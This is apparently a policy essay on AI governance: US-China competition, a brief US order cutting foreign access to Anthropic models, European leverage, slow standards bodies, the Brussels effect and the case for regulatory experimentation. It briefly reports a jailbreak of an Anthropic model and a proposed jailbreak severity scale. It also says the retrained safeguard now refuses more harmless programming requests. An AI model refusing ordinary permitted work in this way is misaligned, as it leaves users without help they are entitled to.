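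If Chinese leaders believe the warning, they have less to gain from racing, and an agreement becomes a matter of each side reassuring the other. But an essay in a party journal is weak evidence of what they would accept in negotiations. They have not offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories, and American labs have not invited Chinese officials in either.

### Europe regulates models it does not build

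The leading labs are American, so a strict rule affects Europe and the United States differently. When the Commission delays an American model, the lab bears much of the direct cost while Europeans benefit from a safer product. Officials in Washington can therefore present European safety rules as a burden on American industry. The delay also hurts Europeans, whose companies and hospitals go without the model.

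Clemens Fuest, president of the German research institute ifo, estimates that Europe controls less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Mistral, France's leading AI company, was reportedly seeking funding in June at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

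Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, argued during the block that the immediate economic harm was small because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available, most tasks did not need the strongest model, and Washington would probably restore access, which it soon did. Shamir thought cyber defence was the main exception, and ENISA's long wait supports this.

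Europe also has leverage. The Netherlands, like Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, supplies essential parts of the chip industry, and the labs need customers and computing power. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in a rival's data centre. Shamir therefore wanted Europe to build computing capacity quickly, so that the labs would need Europe more. But the June order bound Anthropic as an American company, so hosting its servers in Europe would not have kept the models running. Such leverage also works slowly, and the block lasted only 18 days.

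Europe's dependence on foreign AI models gives it a reason to want common tests, because it has to trust those models, but also encourages it to spend on separate technology. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes an EU plan to reduce reliance on American suppliers with measures that many had previously recommended against Chinese suppliers. President Macron said that France would not buy models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch".

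Shamir recommended that middle powers such as Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and India align their evaluations and incident monitoring with Europe's. Von der Leyen's offer to Canada and the United Kingdom in September was close to this recommendation. The block may have influenced her choice of partners, but it cannot be the only reason, because she was still proposing joint leadership with the United States five days after the block began.

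### Standards take years and models take months

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later, in November. An ISO project that used its full 36 months would take about seven times as long. The comment and voting periods alone take 38 weeks, which is also longer than the gap between the two releases. The EU's first AI standard was published more than three years after the Commission requested it.

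Companies can write something much faster. By the time the June controls ended, Anthropic had begun a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It proposed four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can somebody find it?

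On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might have let the government check that claim before it issued the order. But the proposal came from the company whose model was in dispute, and it did not specify a score at which a government should act. A slower process gives outsiders a chance to object to problems like these.

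Slow procedures explain only part of the failure to converge. They are a serious obstacle to agreeing on detailed tests, which new models soon make obsolete. They matter far less for duties such as keeping records, reporting an incident within three days or giving an inspector access, because these duties don't depend on what the latest model can do. Governments could have agreed in 2023 on a rule for reporting incidents and still be using it.

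### Does the Brussels effect work for AI?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through the market, without a treaty. A company that wants European customers must follow EU rules, and may then follow them everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Other governments may later copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their rivals to do the same.

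Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large. The regulator must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and it must choose strict ones. The rules must protect people who cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version of their product for Europe.

Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with European rules spreading beyond Europe. Most of the leading American developers signed the European code of practice a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Training a separate model for Europe would also be very expensive, so if a developer tests a model for the AI Office and fixes a dangerous flaw, users in Brazil benefit too. South Korea's law resembles the European one, and Anthropic has called for California to use the EU's compute threshold.

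But Meta refused to sign the code. Several signatories had published their own safety frameworks before it existed, so part of what it required was already their practice. There is little public evidence that any of them changed how they trained a frontier model because of it.

Companies have also treated Europe differently after training their models. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 under a licence that denied people and companies based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In July 2025 OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent elsewhere before releasing it in most European countries. OpenAI did not attribute the delay to the AI Act, and Europe has other relevant laws. Still, both cases show that a developer can respond to European rules by holding a product back in Europe instead of changing it for everyone.

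The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be stronger for rules about the model itself than for rules about how companies offer it. It has little influence on models that never reach the European market.

The clearest recent example of Bradford's mechanism is Washington's June order, which applied only to foreigners. Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so it cut off all users. To get the order lifted, it then trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Programmers in Lisbon now use a stricter model because of a decision by American officials. A lab's home country can produce this effect faster than the countries where its customers live.

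### Are rival rules useful experiments?

Some people think governments should not hurry to converge. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, and a bad rule adopted worldwide would be hard to correct. If jurisdictions try different approaches, each can copy what succeeds. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic argument in 1932, when he praised the freedom of a single state to "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country".

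Research on standards offers some support for this view. Mattli and Büthe found few systematic differences in how firms rated the technical quality of American and European domestic standards, although Americans produce theirs through competition and Europeans through central bodies. Rival testing institutes can also find each other's mistakes, as the British, American and Singaporean teams did when they compared scores.

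A lax AI rule in one country can put people in another at risk if a model trained under that rule breaks into foreign computers, which weakens Brandeis's argument that experiments can be run "without risk to the rest of the country." The effects of different rules are also hard to tell apart, because the same few companies sell the same models almost everywhere. From January 2027, for example, New York and California will have different deadlines for incident reports. If accidents become rarer, nobody will be able to tell which deadline helped, since both will apply to many of the same developers.

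Severe accidents are, with luck, also too rare to provide quick results. Suppose that one set of rules leaves a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a better set leaves 2.5 percent, and that the two really could be kept apart. The chance that neither has a catastrophe in five years is:

0.95⁵ × 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.68

In about two cases out of three, the worse rules would look as good as the better ones after five years. Governments could learn from a catastrophe, but only after it had done terrible harm.

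Competition can also weaken rules for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The final law, which is closer to California's, lowered the maximum to $3 million. The two states converged mostly on the more lenient text, though New York kept its shorter reporting deadline.

Experiments work best for questions that produce many results quickly, such as which form gets companies to report near misses or which grading method catches more harmful answers. Even then, governments need a few shared definitions. If California counts only break-ins that injure somebody and the EU counts any serious breach, people can learn little about whose rules are better by comparing the totals.
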